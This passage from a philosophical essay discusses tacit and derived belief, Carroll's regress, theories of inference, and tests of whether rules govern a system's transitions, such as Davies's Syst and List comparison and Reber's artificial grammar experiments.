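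In another of Audi's examples, a man telling a story at dinner is talking too loudly. If he asked himself whether he was too loud, he would realise at once that he was. But he hasn't asked himself, and it seems wrong to say that he already believes it. The condition about new evidence may deal with this case, since he might have to listen to himself to find out. If his mind has already registered how loud he is, however, the condition doesn't help, and swift derivability wrongly counts him as already believing it.

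Eric Schwitzgebel gives an example that requires no perception. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is, and the digits of 112 add up to 4, so anyone who knows this rule can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3. Schwitzgebel thinks that most people don't believe this until they add the digits, and before that are only disposed to believe it. But working it out takes no more steps than adding 68 and 57. Anyone who is willing to count the answer to that addition as a belief, but reluctant to count the fact about 112 as one, must be relying on something other than the number of steps.

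Kaye finds it too drastic to accept Audi's distinction and say that people believe only what they store. He may have no beliefs about what is in an unfamiliar room before he enters it, and he has none about 78 × 67 before he calculates it. But once he is in the room, he says he would like to claim that he knew "there are no anteaters in this room" before the thought occurred to him, since it wasn't as though he had no opinion. If only stored propositions count as beliefs, he no more believed this beforehand than he believed the answer to the multiplication.

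William Lycan objected to a related proposal, that a person implicitly believes p if they would judge that p as soon as they considered it. He imagined people who hate being undecided and immediately answer yes or no to any proposition they meet. They are disposed to make countless judgements, but it would be odd to say they already hold all those beliefs. A defender of swift derivability can answer that a snap judgement is not derived from stored beliefs. Kaye gives an example that is harder to answer, in which a scientist has never thought of a certain theory, though it explains her data and fits everything else she believes. When a colleague suggests it, she sees at once that it must be true. She has plainly acquired a new belief, even though her reasons for it were already among her explicit beliefs.

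Kaye argues that any time limit will count some new beliefs as old ones, as with the scientist, and exclude some things that people already believed. For example, a shopkeeper might need ten seconds to untangle "there is no day on which it is false that the shop is shut at midnight", though she has relied for years on the shop being shut at midnight.

Kaye also considers two replacements for the time limit. The first is that new beliefs come from conscious reasoning and implicit beliefs from unconscious reasoning. But a man who comes home, sees his wife's coat and unconsciously infers that she is in has formed a new belief. The second is that the mind has one process for bringing out implicit beliefs and another for forming new ones. But if psychologists discovered 23 processes of inference, Kaye argues, they could not sort them into these two kinds without already knowing how the kinds differ.

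Mark Crimmins proposed a solution in 1992, which was to treat tacit beliefs as virtual. A person tacitly believes p if it is as if they explicitly believed it. On this view, quick derivation matters only because it can make someone behave as they would if they had stored the proposition. The storyteller would probably lower his voice if he believed that he was talking too loudly, and the scientist would have used the theory in her work if she had believed it. Neither acts this way, so neither has the belief, however quickly they would agree to it. The shopkeeper does act as if she had stored "the shop is shut at midnight", so she believes it, even though she answers slowly when it is put to her in a tangled sentence.

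Crimmins's account handles these cases better than a time limit does, but it is harder to apply. Someone could behave as if they had stored a proposition in some respects and not in others, and the investigator would then have to decide how much similarity is enough. The account also brings the representationalist close to dispositionalism, since it makes most of a person's beliefs depend on how they are disposed to behave. Kaye goes further and identifies all belief with a disposition to use an appropriate representation in reasoning and decisions, whether or not the person stores it beforehand.

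For testing a particular system, the two approaches work best together. Swift derivability explains how a system could act on a proposition that it doesn't store, but doesn't establish that it does. In cases like the scientist's, whether the system acts on the proposition determines whether it counts as believing it.

### The problem of tacit belief

In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel uses derived beliefs to argue against representationalism itself. People might have stored any of a huge number of nearly redundant representations, and the representationalist has to say which. He calls this the problem of tacit belief. *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) sets it out at length with the example of Cynthia, who has four bottles of a cheap beer, Lucky Lager, in her refrigerator door.

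If Cynthia stores only that fact, she can quickly derive that there are fewer than five bottles there, that there is beer in the fridge, that there is cheap beer in the kitchen, and so on. Schwitzgebel imagines nine features that such beliefs could specify, such as brand, price and location, each with ten possible values, which gives a billion combinations. If Cynthia stored even 1% of them, she would have 10 million representations of one trivial set of facts. So almost all her beliefs about the beer must be derived, and representationalists are misleading when they describe stored beliefs as the normal case.

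Schwitzgebel then asks which of these beliefs she stores. She might store "there is Lucky Lager in the fridge" and derive "there is beer in the fridge". If she never buys any other brand, she might instead store the second and derive the first. She might also store both, or derive both from something else. He says the difference between these cases has no practical importance, plays no part in how we ordinarily describe people's beliefs, and has no support from cognitive science. He doubts that current methods could test for it.

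Cynthia's case shows that ordinary behaviour seldom reveals exactly what a person stores. It does less damage to the claim that she believes there is beer in the fridge, because she believes this whether she stores it or derives it. Representationalists can also deny that she stores sentences. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023), a reply to Schwitzgebel's earlier work, defends representationalism partly on the grounds that people store beliefs in various formats. A mental image of the refrigerator door, like a map, could represent many of these facts at once.

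We can also sometimes test whether a belief is stored or derived, because a derived belief depends on its premises. Suppose Cynthia learns that Lucky Lager is actually a ginger ale. If she was deriving "there is beer in the fridge" from the brand, she should stop acting on it immediately. If she had stored it separately, she might keep offering people beer until she noticed the conflict. This is weak evidence with people, because Cynthia might notice the conflict immediately even if she had stored the belief. An engineer can test this more cleanly in a program with a readable memory by deleting the premise and checking whether the conclusion disappears too.

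Schwitzgebel adds that anyone with conflicting beliefs may turn out to believe everything. In classical logic, any claim follows from a contradiction in just two steps. From "the street runs east–west" one can infer "the street runs east–west or the moon is made of cheese". Adding "the street does not run east–west" gives "the moon is made of cheese". A time limit can't exclude a derivation this short. But the criterion concerns what a system would infer, and people don't reason this way. Someone who considers what the moon is made of will draw on what they know about the moon. Doyle writes that an agent that notices a conflict can also pick out a consistent part of its manifest beliefs and reason from that alone.

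### Four behavioural tests

An investigator usually has to judge from behaviour whether a system has a derived belief. Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* describes the cluster of dispositions that we associate with believing that there is beer in the fridge. The cluster is open-ended and includes drawing further conclusions, such as that there is beer in the house. Dispositionalists use clusters like this to say what belief is, but a representationalist can use the same dispositions as evidence of belief. Four are especially useful for testing whether a system believes that p: how it answers a direct question, how long it takes to answer, whether it is surprised if p proves false, and whether it relies on p in action without prompting.

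Asking is the easiest test and the most likely to mislead, because it can create the belief it was meant to detect. If someone asks Kaye whether 78 × 67 = 5,226, he can work it out, say yes and remember the answer. He now has an explicit belief that he didn't have before he was asked. The same thing happens on a smaller scale with 68 + 57. The question also supplies the proposition, and checking a proposition can be much easier than thinking of it, as the scientist found when her colleague suggested the theory.

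Asking can also fail to reveal a belief that is there. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, discuss Kate, who has memorised the year Queen Elizabeth died. She is asked for it in a history test, but before she can recall it the teacher announces that only one minute is left, and she panics. If she then failed to answer confidently, that would be poor evidence that she had never stored the date.

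Response time is some evidence of how many steps a person needs to reach an answer. Someone who takes longer over sums that need more carrying is probably calculating the answers, while someone whose time doesn't vary with the number of steps may be recalling them. One slow answer shows little, however, because people also need time to understand a question, and some stored facts are slower to recall than others. Schwitzgebel makes this point about comparing Cynthia's response times to questions about beer and about Lucky Lager. He is equally cautious about looking for activity in brain regions associated with inference, since those regions might be active for other reasons. Timing works better across a series of questions that differ only in the number of steps.

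Testing for surprise doesn't require anyone to mention the proposition first. If Cynthia opened the fridge and found 200 bottles, she would be astonished, which suggests she had taken it for granted that there were fewer than 100. But she might have derived this only when she saw the bottles, by comparing them with the four she remembered. People can also be surprised by something they had no opinion about, such as a sudden bang. So surprise is good evidence that an event conflicts with something the person believes, but weaker evidence of which belief it conflicts with.

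Unprompted action is the best of the four. When the teacher in the planets example picked up a packet of ten discs, nobody had asked her whether there were fewer than ten planets. But an action usually fits many beliefs. If Cynthia invites three friends round and promises each of them a beer, she may be relying on having at least three bottles, or exactly four, or plenty. An investigator can distinguish these by changing the situation. If Cynthia buys more beer when she invites five friends but not when she invites four, she is probably relying on having at least four bottles and fewer than five.

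An investigator should first watch what the system does, then arrange for p to prove false and look for surprise, and ask about p only at the end. Asking first can ruin the other tests, because the system may work out an answer when asked and then act on it.

### When memory is fragmented

All four tests can give a puzzling result if a system stores the premises but doesn't combine them. Drayson discusses an example from David Lewis about someone who believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs imply that the third is false. The inference takes one step, well within any reasonable limit, but the person had not made it.

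Lewis attributed this to his beliefs being broken into overlapping fragments, with different fragments coming into action in different situations. A person might use the belief about the street when giving directions and the one about the railway when choosing a train, and never have both in mind at once. In that case, "the street and the railway are not parallel" would not be a derived belief, even though its premises were in the explicit base and the rule was easy. A test that treats everything in memory as available at once will credit people with conclusions they would not reach.

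Drayson describes two later versions of this idea. Andy Egan suggests that different beliefs guide different parts of a person's behaviour in different contexts. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo propose that, to explain what someone does, we have to specify which information is available to them for which purpose. If we apply this to swift derivability, we would measure the distance to p from the information the system can use for a particular task, not from everything it stores. The same person may then have a derived belief for one task but not for another.

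Asking about the belief can also interfere with this test, because the question may bring the fragments together. An investigator who asks "the street runs east–west and the railway runs north–south, so are they parallel?" has supplied both premises. A correct answer shows what the person can conclude after this reminder, but not whether they would have acted on that conclusion before it. The reminder can still help show why a derivation failed. The investigator can first check that the person recalls each premise separately, then present both at once. If the person now draws the conclusion, the earlier obstacle was access. If they recall both premises and understand the question but still can't see what follows, they probably lack the rule needed to derive the conclusion.

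## Why some rules must work without being stored as beliefs

The small system that concluded "the shop is shut" never stored the rule it followed. Its engineer could have written the rule into memory beside the opening time, which would have made it an explicit belief like the others. That would work for this rule and almost any other, but not for all of a system's rules at once.

### Carroll's regress

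The classic argument for this is a comic dialogue from 1895 by the logician and children's author Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down a piece of reasoning from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

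The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z must be true if they are, and it challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant the missing link:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise agrees, provided that Achilles writes C in his notebook. Achilles then says that anyone who accepts A, B and C must accept Z. The Tortoise points out that this is another conditional, which someone might fail to see, so he writes that down too:

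- (D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts D and still asks why it should accept Z. Achilles answers that logic would force it to, and the Tortoise has him write this down as E. When the narrator returns months later, they have reached step 1,001, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

If S₀ is the list containing A and B, and Sₙ is the list after n additions, each new list is

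Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ plus "if everything in Sₙ is true, Z is true".

Z follows logically from S₀, and so from every later list, but it never appears on any of them. The Tortoise had enough premises at the start but never infers Z from them, and adding another premise only gives it more to reason from without making it draw the inference.

Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in their introduction to Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that it received no response in his lifetime, though logicians had replied immediately to an earlier puzzle of his. Philosophers of logic now regard the dialogue as a classic.

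### Skills and machines

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) recast the Tortoise as a dull pupil who understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows from them. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil recites this along with the premises but still can't see that the conclusion follows, and a further conditional doesn't help him either.

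Ryle thought the same problem arises for skills. A poor chess player could memorise every maxim a clever player knows and still play badly. He might not think of the right maxim at the right moment, or see how to apply it. If applying a maxim always required another maxim about how to apply it, he could never make a move.

Ryle argued against the doctrine that to act intelligently is to consider a proposition about what to do and then act on it. Considering a proposition is itself something people can do intelligently or stupidly. Under the doctrine, doing it intelligently would require first considering another proposition, and so on without end, so no intelligent act could ever begin. He compared this to a world where nobody can borrow money because nobody has any. He held that knowing a rule of inference is knowing how to move from accepting some facts to accepting others.

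He also objected to saying that people who reason well without having studied logic know its formulas "implicitly". He argued that a fool could have all this implicit knowledge and not know how to use it. This is a good objection if implicit knowledge is an extra stock of facts that a person must then apply, but it is weaker against governing beliefs, which would already be guiding the person's reasoning.

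Computers face the same regress. Suppose an engineer stores the shop rule as a sentence, R1: "If a shop opens later than the present time, it is shut." For R1 to have any effect, something has to find it, match it to this shop and this time, and write down the result. If the computer can do this only by looking up another rule, it needs R2: "When the stored facts meet a rule's condition, write down the rule's result." But R2 is also a sentence in memory, so the computer needs R3 to tell it how to apply R2, and so on, and it never concludes that the shop is shut. Real computers avoid this because their circuits carry out basic instructions without looking up how to do so. One program may interpret another, and a third may interpret that one, but the circuits run the last program directly.

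### What the regress proves

The regress proves that any system that draws conclusions makes some transitions without using a stored premise that licenses them. Storing a very general premise, such as "whatever follows from true premises is true", would not change this, because the system would have to apply that premise too.

Something must take the system from premises to conclusion, but the regress argument doesn't show whether that is a belief in a rule, a habit or a circuit. If it is a belief, it can't work by serving as one more premise.

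Every system must have some rule that works without being stored, but it needn't be the same rule in every system. One engineer might store R1 and build R2 into the circuits, another might build in both, and a third might store both and build in something more basic to read them. A system can also store a rule that it has built in. For example, a logic teacher can recite modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", but she could reason in accordance with it long before she learned its name.

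### Exchanging premises for rules

Engineers can often encode the same information as either a premise or a rule. Suppose one program stores the sentence "all whales are mammals". When it is given the fact that Moby is a whale, it applies a general rule (from "all F are G" and "x is F", infer "x is G") and concludes that Moby is a mammal. Another program stores nothing about whales in general, but has the rule "from 'x is a whale', infer 'x is a mammal'". It reaches the same conclusion about Moby and any other whale in its input.

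Rules about particular subjects, like this one, are common in discussions of inference. *Constitutive Rules and Rules of Inference* (1998) treats "smoke signals fire" as a rule that permits someone who believes there is smoke to believe there is fire.

Although the two programs agree about individual whales, they differ in what else they can do. If someone asks whether all whales are mammals, the program with the premise can look up the answer. The program with the rule has no such sentence, so it could work out the answer only if it could also suppose that some arbitrary thing is a whale, apply its rule and generalise from the result. If both programs are given the information that all mammals have lungs, the one with the premise can conclude that all whales have lungs without information about any particular whale. Given suitable logical rules, it can also infer "this animal is not a whale"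 from "this animal is not a mammal", whereas the whale rule runs in only one direction. If an exception is found, the program with the premise can correct its mistake by deleting a sentence, but someone may have to rebuild the other program.

An engineer could turn every general premise into a rule, but not every rule into a premise. Replacing the whale rule with the premise "all whales are mammals" works only because the program has a more general rule for using that sentence. Achilles lacked such a rule when he replaced the step from A and B to Z with the premise C, so he had nothing that would take the Tortoise from A, B and C to Z.

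If a system treats all whales as mammals, it may store that claim as a premise or follow a rule. To tell which, an investigator has to run further tests of how the system's transitions work.

### Boghossian's taking condition

Not every transition between thoughts is an inference, and philosophers disagree about what makes one an inference. Paul Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts with someone who remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. It isn't enough that the earlier beliefs cause the later one. In an example he takes from Alvin Plantinga, a man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee, which stains his shirt. His belief about Aline thus causes him to believe that his shirt is stained, but he hasn't inferred one from the other.

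A more direct causal link would not be enough for inference either. Boghossian imagines a habitual depressive whose thought "I am having so much fun" regularly makes him think that there is a great deal of suffering in the world, though he isn't inferring the second thought from the first. According to Boghossian, a thinker making an inference must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this, a requirement he calls the Taking Condition. It would also explain why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but without the proof an ordinary person can't see the axioms as supporting it.

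"Taking" looks very much like what Achilles asked the Tortoise to accept. If taking means believing "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion", and that belief is another premise, Carroll's regress begins again. Boghossian considers treating the belief as a background belief instead. But a background belief differs from a premise in that the thinker doesn't base the conclusion on it, so this account relies on the notion of basing, which he set out to explain.

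Boghossian then considers whether taking premises to support a conclusion is a matter of following a rule, such as modus ponens. His example of a rule is "answer any email that calls for an answer immediately". To follow it, a person seemingly has to know what the rule requires, notice that an email has arrived and conclude that they should answer it now. That last step is an inference, so following a rule would require inference, which would itself require following a rule. Boghossian accepts that inference is rule-following and gives up on explaining rule-following in simpler terms. This avoids the regress but leaves unexplained how a rule guides anyone.

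He later gave a fuller reply in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018). He suggests that people take premises to support a conclusion by intuition rather than by a further inference. They have a vivid impression that whenever premises like these are true, the conclusion must be too. Taking can then guide them without inference, just as a tennis player can be guided by a general intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right, without reasoning from it during a rally. In quick, everyday inferences the taking is tacit, like a person's grasp of the steps for unlocking a phone once they have become automatic.

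The tennis example stops the regress by allowing a general state to produce a particular response without any further taking. A critic can then ask why the premises could not produce the conclusion in the same way. Crispin Wright (2012) thinks the Taking Condition should be dropped, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't plausibly account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. Wolos (2016), in *That Seems Right*, adds that people often have no access to the premises or rules behind their conclusions. One of his examples is a woman who solves a puzzle on her phone through a primitive bias towards things that match.

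Boghossian's best defence is that we hold people responsible for reasoning well or badly, which makes sense only if reasoning is something they do. He excludes machines because we hold their designers or users responsible instead. On his view, the small system's transition to "the shop is shut" was not an inference.

### Inference by built-in rules

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, think inference needs much less. On their account, a rule is built into a system's architecture if, other things being equal, the system produces a representation that fits the rule's result whenever it has one that meets the rule's condition. The system needs no representation of the rule, so it has nothing to look up and no regress arises. The transition is an inference if it depends on the logical structure of the representations and no outside factor is responsible for it. Modus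 ponens qualifies because it works the same way whatever "p" and "q" are about.

They cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues as evidence that people make such inferences unconsciously. Participants saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds, followed by "p" for 50 milliseconds, with masking images before and after it so that they were not aware of it. This made them quicker to process "q". Showing them "q" in the same way did not make them quicker to process "p", as it should have if they had simply associated the two. The experiment supports the claim that people can follow a logical rule without consciously taking the premises to support the conclusion, but it doesn't show whether their minds store that rule.

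Boghossian objects that without taking, the process is a black box: a thinker has one thought and then finds themselves with another, as the depressive does. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can reply that associations and inferences change in different ways. Someone who discovers that bananas are really red will stop inferring that a thing is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. Reasons of this kind don't change an association, which weakens only when one of the two things repeatedly comes up without the other. The depressive would keep having the gloomy thought even if he became convinced that his having fun was no evidence of suffering.

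This reply distinguishes inference from association but doesn't explain why we hold people responsible for their inferences. Patronnikov, in *The representational structure of implicit attitudes*, separates accounts that define inference by the structure of mental processes from those that define it in terms of knowledge and justification. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give the first kind of account and don't address justification, which is Boghossian's main interest.

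Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do allow for a richer kind of taking, in which a person endorses the step from premises to conclusion. They imagine a logician who rejects modus ponens but still reasons by it because it is built into her mind. Unlike most people, she isn't disposed to think "this, therefore that", so she doesn't endorse the step. Her position is strange, and *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) argues that any good account of inference must explain this sort of strangeness. The paper compares it to Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "it is raining, but I don't believe it". Boghossian can say that someone who draws a conclusion while denying that the premises support it contradicts their own taking. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can say something similar about people who endorse their inferences, but not about the logician, who doesn't endorse hers.

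On their account, a transition that follows the whale rule is not an inference, even if the rule is built in, because the rule depends on what "whale" means and not on logical structure. They predict that people make a similar step, from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured", either by using a stored premise, that red things are coloured, together with a logical rule, or through an association that the right kind of experience could break. If this is also true of whales and shops, people's generalisations about particular subjects are either explicit beliefs or associations, and the best candidates for governing beliefs in people are rules of logic. An engineer could still build a whale rule into a machine.

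## Testing whether a rule governs a system's transitions

People also seem to follow many rules of grammar that they can't state. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that everyone who speaks a language knows its grammar, and is also born knowing a universal grammar common to all human languages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives an example: English speakers can tell that "Ben is liked by Nancy" is the passive form of "Nancy likes Ben", but few could say exactly what rule turns one into the other. Philosophers call this supposed knowledge tacit because speakers can't put the rules into words or bring them to mind.

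The same article compares speakers with a cyclist rounding a corner. A complicated set of equations describes her movements, but she doesn't need to know the equations to keep her balance. Perhaps grammatical rules merely describe speech in the same way. Anyone who says that a rule governs what a person does must therefore show more than that the person's behavior conforms to it.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

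Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished fitting from guiding. A rule fits behaviour if it describes the behaviour truly, as the law of falling bodies fits a dropped stone. It guides behaviour only if it helps to cause it, and for Quine this required the person to know the rule and be able to state it. He imagined two grammars of English that count the same sentences as well formed. Boys at two Danish schools learn English, each school using a different grammar, and they end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who were taught it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding it.

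Chomsky needed something in between, a rule that guides speakers even though they can't state it. Quine agreed that speakers must have some general habit for building sentences, since nobody could learn endlessly many sentences one by one. He questioned the further claim that they unconsciously use one grammar when another would yield the same sentences. Suppose one grammar divides "Ann likes Bob" into "Ann" and "likes Bob", while another divides it into "Ann likes" and "Bob". Both grammars allow the sentence, so speakers' acceptance of it doesn't favour either division. Asking speakers which division is real doesn't help, because linguists don't understand the question themselves until they have a test for it.

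Thomas Nagel suggested in 1969 that speakers can recognise a correctly formulated rule "from the inside", much as a patient in psychoanalysis may come to acknowledge a repressed feeling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Stephen Stich's reply that most rules of grammar are too abstract and technical for this. Recognition would also be poor evidence of which rule had governed a person's speech beforehand. For example, a boy who learned from the Latin-style book might find Jespersen's rules obviously right when he first read them.

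Quine did not think the problem was hopeless. He wanted evidence other than which sentences people accept, such as their readiness to make some transformations or inferences and not others.

### One cause for many transitions

Gareth Evans proposed a criterion in 1981, using a small artificial language. The language has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. One theory of the language has 100 statements, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has 21 statements, with one for each name (e.g. "a" refers to John), one for each predicate (e.g. "F" applies to bald things) and one for how names and predicates combine. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, so the speakers' understanding of the sentences fits both.

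Wright (1986) explains in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* that Evans thought the theories could still differ in what they implied about the speakers. Someone who tacitly knows the second theory has 20 internal states, one for each name and predicate. Two of these states help cause the person's response to any sentence, and each state helps cause responses to ten sentences. Someone who had learned the sentences separately would have 100 states instead. Evans expected the first person to understand a new sentence as soon as they knew both words in it. If they lost a word through illness or forgetfulness, they should tend to stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it.

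Evans also thought that a good enough neuroscience would settle the matter. Wright considers this a mistake, because the evidence about learning and loss would determine which neuroscientific theory to accept.

Christopher Peacocke and Martin Davies developed Evans's idea into a more general test. A system tacitly knows a rule if one internal component, the common causal factor, helps cause all the transitions that fall under the rule. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, called Davies's version the best account then available. She states it for whole theories. Each proposition in the theory must have its own element inside the person, and the causal relations among these elements must match the logical relations among the propositions. Investigators can seldom observe the elements directly, so they look for beliefs that a person loses or changes together.

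### Syst and List

Davies's example compares two systems that read three-letter strings aloud. Each string combines one of 5 initial consonants, one of 5 vowels and one of 5 final consonants, which makes 125 strings. These might include "bat", "hen" and "fod". The first system, Syst, has 15 letter-sound rules, one for each letter. The second, List, stores the pronunciation of each of the 125 strings separately.

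Syst uses three rules to read each string. Each rule contributes to 25 strings. For example, an initial b can go with any of 5 vowels and any of 5 final consonants. Both systems read every string correctly, so both conform to all 15 rules, and a listener could not tell them apart.

Syst and List lose different abilities when they are damaged. If Syst loses its rule for b, it can no longer read the 25 strings that begin with b, a fifth of the total, though it may still manage their last two sounds. It reads the other 100 as before. List has no such rule, so if it loses the entry for "bat", it still reads the other 124 strings, including the 24 others that begin with b. To fail as Syst does, it would have to lose the entries for all 25 strings that begin with b. If it lost 25 entries at random, the chance that they would all have the same letter in the same place is less than one in a trillion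 trillion.

Losing two rules allows a more detailed prediction. If both are rules for vowels, no string depends on both, and Syst loses 50 strings. If one is for b and the other for a, the five strings that begin "ba" depend on both, so Syst loses only 25 + 25 − 5 = 45. In general, if it loses x rules for initial consonants, y for vowels and z for final consonants, the number of strings it can still read is

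(5 − x)(5 − y)(5 − z).

Losing one rule of each kind would therefore leave 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 strings. We would have no reason to expect these numbers from List.

Suppose a spelling reform gives initial s the sound of "sh". Once Syst changes one rule, it reads all 25 strings that begin with s in the new way, including those nobody has corrected. List needs 25 corrections, and if it gets only the one for "sit", it will still read "sun" in the old way. Exceptions are easier to add to List. If the reform affects only "sun", List changes one entry, whereas Syst must either add a special rule for that string or change its general rule and get the other 24 wrong.

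Syst can in principle learn all its rules from five strings that together contain each letter once, such as "bad", "feg", "hin", "mop" and "sut". Once it has worked out which part of the sound goes with which letter, it can read the other 120 strings without having seen them. List has to learn all 125. If the alphabet gains a sixth vowel, Syst needs one new rule to read the 25 new strings, while List needs 25 new entries.

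An engineer could use the same approach on the system that concludes shops are shut before they open. If one component compares the times for every shop, changing that component should change the system's conclusions about all of them, and the system should also handle a new shop. A system that relied on a list of shops and times would have no entry for the new shop.

### Whether a list could do as well

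Wright doubts that evidence of this kind supports Evans's second theory. Someone could keep the list of 100 meanings and add claims about causes, for instance that a single brain state is involved in the speaker's understanding of every sentence containing "a". The expanded list would predict the same patterns of learning and loss. We could likewise describe Syst by listing its 125 pronunciations and adding that one component is involved in the 25 that begin with b.

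One possible reply uses a version of List that keeps its entries in five drawers, one for each initial letter. If the b drawer jams, List loses the same 25 strings that Syst loses when its rule for b is lost, because List needs the drawer to read them. But the drawer has no effect on how the strings sound. Changing the sound of b still takes 25 corrections, and List still cannot read a new string that begins with b. Syst's component for b explains why all 25 readings start with the same sound. A common causal factor must therefore explain the pattern that the rule describes. It is not enough for the transitions to depend on a common factor, since they all depend on the power supply too. Wright could add this requirement to the claims about causes, but he would then be stating the rule.

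His other complaint is that Evans described 20 states for a theory with 21 statements, and no state corresponds to the statement about how names and predicates combine. Evans built the combination into his definitions of the other states. For example, knowing that "a" refers to John is roughly a disposition to judge that a sentence joining "a" to a predicate is true if and only if John is as the predicate describes.

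Syst raises a similar question, because it has to put its three sounds together in the right order. If one component does this for all 125 strings, Syst may have a 16th rule. Losing all the strings when that component is removed would be poor evidence for a rule this general, since Syst would also fall silent if its loudspeaker broke. Altering the component to see whether the order of the sounds changes in every string would be more informative.

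### Stored rules and built-in rules

Engineers could build Syst in two ways. In one, a memory contains 15 sentences, such as "an initial b sounds like the start of 'bee'", and a processor finds the sentences for a string's letters and carries them out. In the other, each letter activates its own circuit, which produces the sound, and no memory contains the rule. Cognitive scientists call the first system rule-explicit and the second rule-implicit. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out in 1988 that a conventional computer can be rule-implicit with respect to its program.

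Both versions of Syst pass Davies's test. The common causal factor for the 25 strings beginning with b is a stored sentence in the first version and a circuit in the second, and removing either has the same effect on what Syst can read. Passing the test shows that something inside the system makes the rule's contribution to all 25 transitions, whether it is a sentence or a circuit.

The vision scientist David Marr had distinguished the function a system computes from the steps by which it computes it. In 1986 Peacocke added a level between these two, called level 1.5. At this level, psychologists identify the information the system draws on. Syst and List compute the same function but draw on different information. The two versions of Syst draw on the same information and differ only in the steps they take.

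An engineer can tell those two versions apart much as one would the two whale programs, by asking how an initial b sounds or by checking whether changing a rule requires rewriting a sentence or altering a circuit. Damage to the processor also helps distinguish them, because in the rule-explicit version it stops all reading but leaves the 15 sentences intact.

A stored rule that a system uses as true is already an explicit belief, so only the rule-implicit version of Syst could have governing beliefs about how letters sound. We can't inspect a human reader's memory, so we may have good evidence that the reader follows a rule and still not know which version of Syst the reader resembles.

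List also follows a rule, though not one about letters. A single look-up mechanism finds the entry for each string, produces the sound stored with it, and is a common causal factor in all 125 readings. An investigator has to name the rule being tested, because it makes little sense to ask whether a system follows rules in general.

### Artificial grammars

Such tests are hard to run on people's native languages because researchers cannot control what an adult has already heard. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber avoided this problem by making up a finite-state grammar, which is a diagram of points joined by arrows labelled with letters. A grammatical string is the sequence of letters along any path that follows the arrows from the entrance to an exit. For example, such a grammar might allow T, then any number of Ps, then another T.

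Reber told participants only that they were in a memory experiment. In one study, some of them memorised successive sets of grammatical strings and others memorised random strings of the same letters. The first group came to make far fewer errors than the second, so they must have learned something from earlier strings that helped with later ones. In another study, participants memorised 20 grammatical strings. Reber then told them that the strings followed rules and asked them to sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical. They were right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although they could not state the rules. Later experiments have more often found accuracy between 60% and 70%.

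If the participants had been exactly like List, they would have had to guess about every new string. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously abstracted the rules of the grammar. But someone could also do well by learning fragments of the strings. A person who had often seen the pairs TP, PP and PT might accept the new string TPPPT because all its pairs look familiar, without knowing anything else about the grammar.

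Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau tested this in 1990 by having some participants study whole strings while others studied only the pairs of letters that occurred in them. The two groups then sorted new strings about equally well, excluding strings with a forbidden first letter, which participants could not detect from the pairs alone. Lee Brooks and John Vokey proposed that people compare a new string with particular ones they remember. In their experiments, people more readily accepted a string that closely resembled one they had studied, even if it was ungrammatical.

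Someone who has learned pairs is more like Syst than List, because each pair works as a small rule, such as "P may follow T", that contributes to judgements about many strings. The dispute is then close to Quine's problem, since two sets of rules give the same results for most strings and we want to know which set people use. Davies's test suggests how to find out. Suppose the grammar allows TP at the start of a string but forbids it at the end. If people have learned the pair, seeing more strings that begin with TP should make them more willing to accept it anywhere. If they have learned the grammar's own rule, their judgements about TP at the end shouldn't change.

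In 1969 Reber kept the grammar and changed the letters. If TPPT becomes MXXM, knowing which pairs of letters are common no longer helps. Participants who had memorised strings in one set of letters had little trouble with strings from the same grammar in another, but did worse if the letters stayed the same and the grammar changed. This seems to favour the view that they had learned abstract rules. Brooks and Vokey replied that people could have noticed a resemblance between the strings, since TPPT and MXXM both have a doubled letter between two matching ones. In 1996 Martin Redington and Nick Chater showed that models which learned only fragments could reproduce much of the evidence, provided that they matched the new letters to the old ones during the test.

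Hahn and Chater (1998) doubt that experiments can decide between rules and similarity in general, because both kinds of theory are so varied that either kind can fit a wide range of results. They suggest researchers may have to settle for testing particular models. The experiments do show that people learn something more general than a list of strings, but not that what they learn is the grammar in Reber's diagram.

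### Whether the knowledge is unconscious

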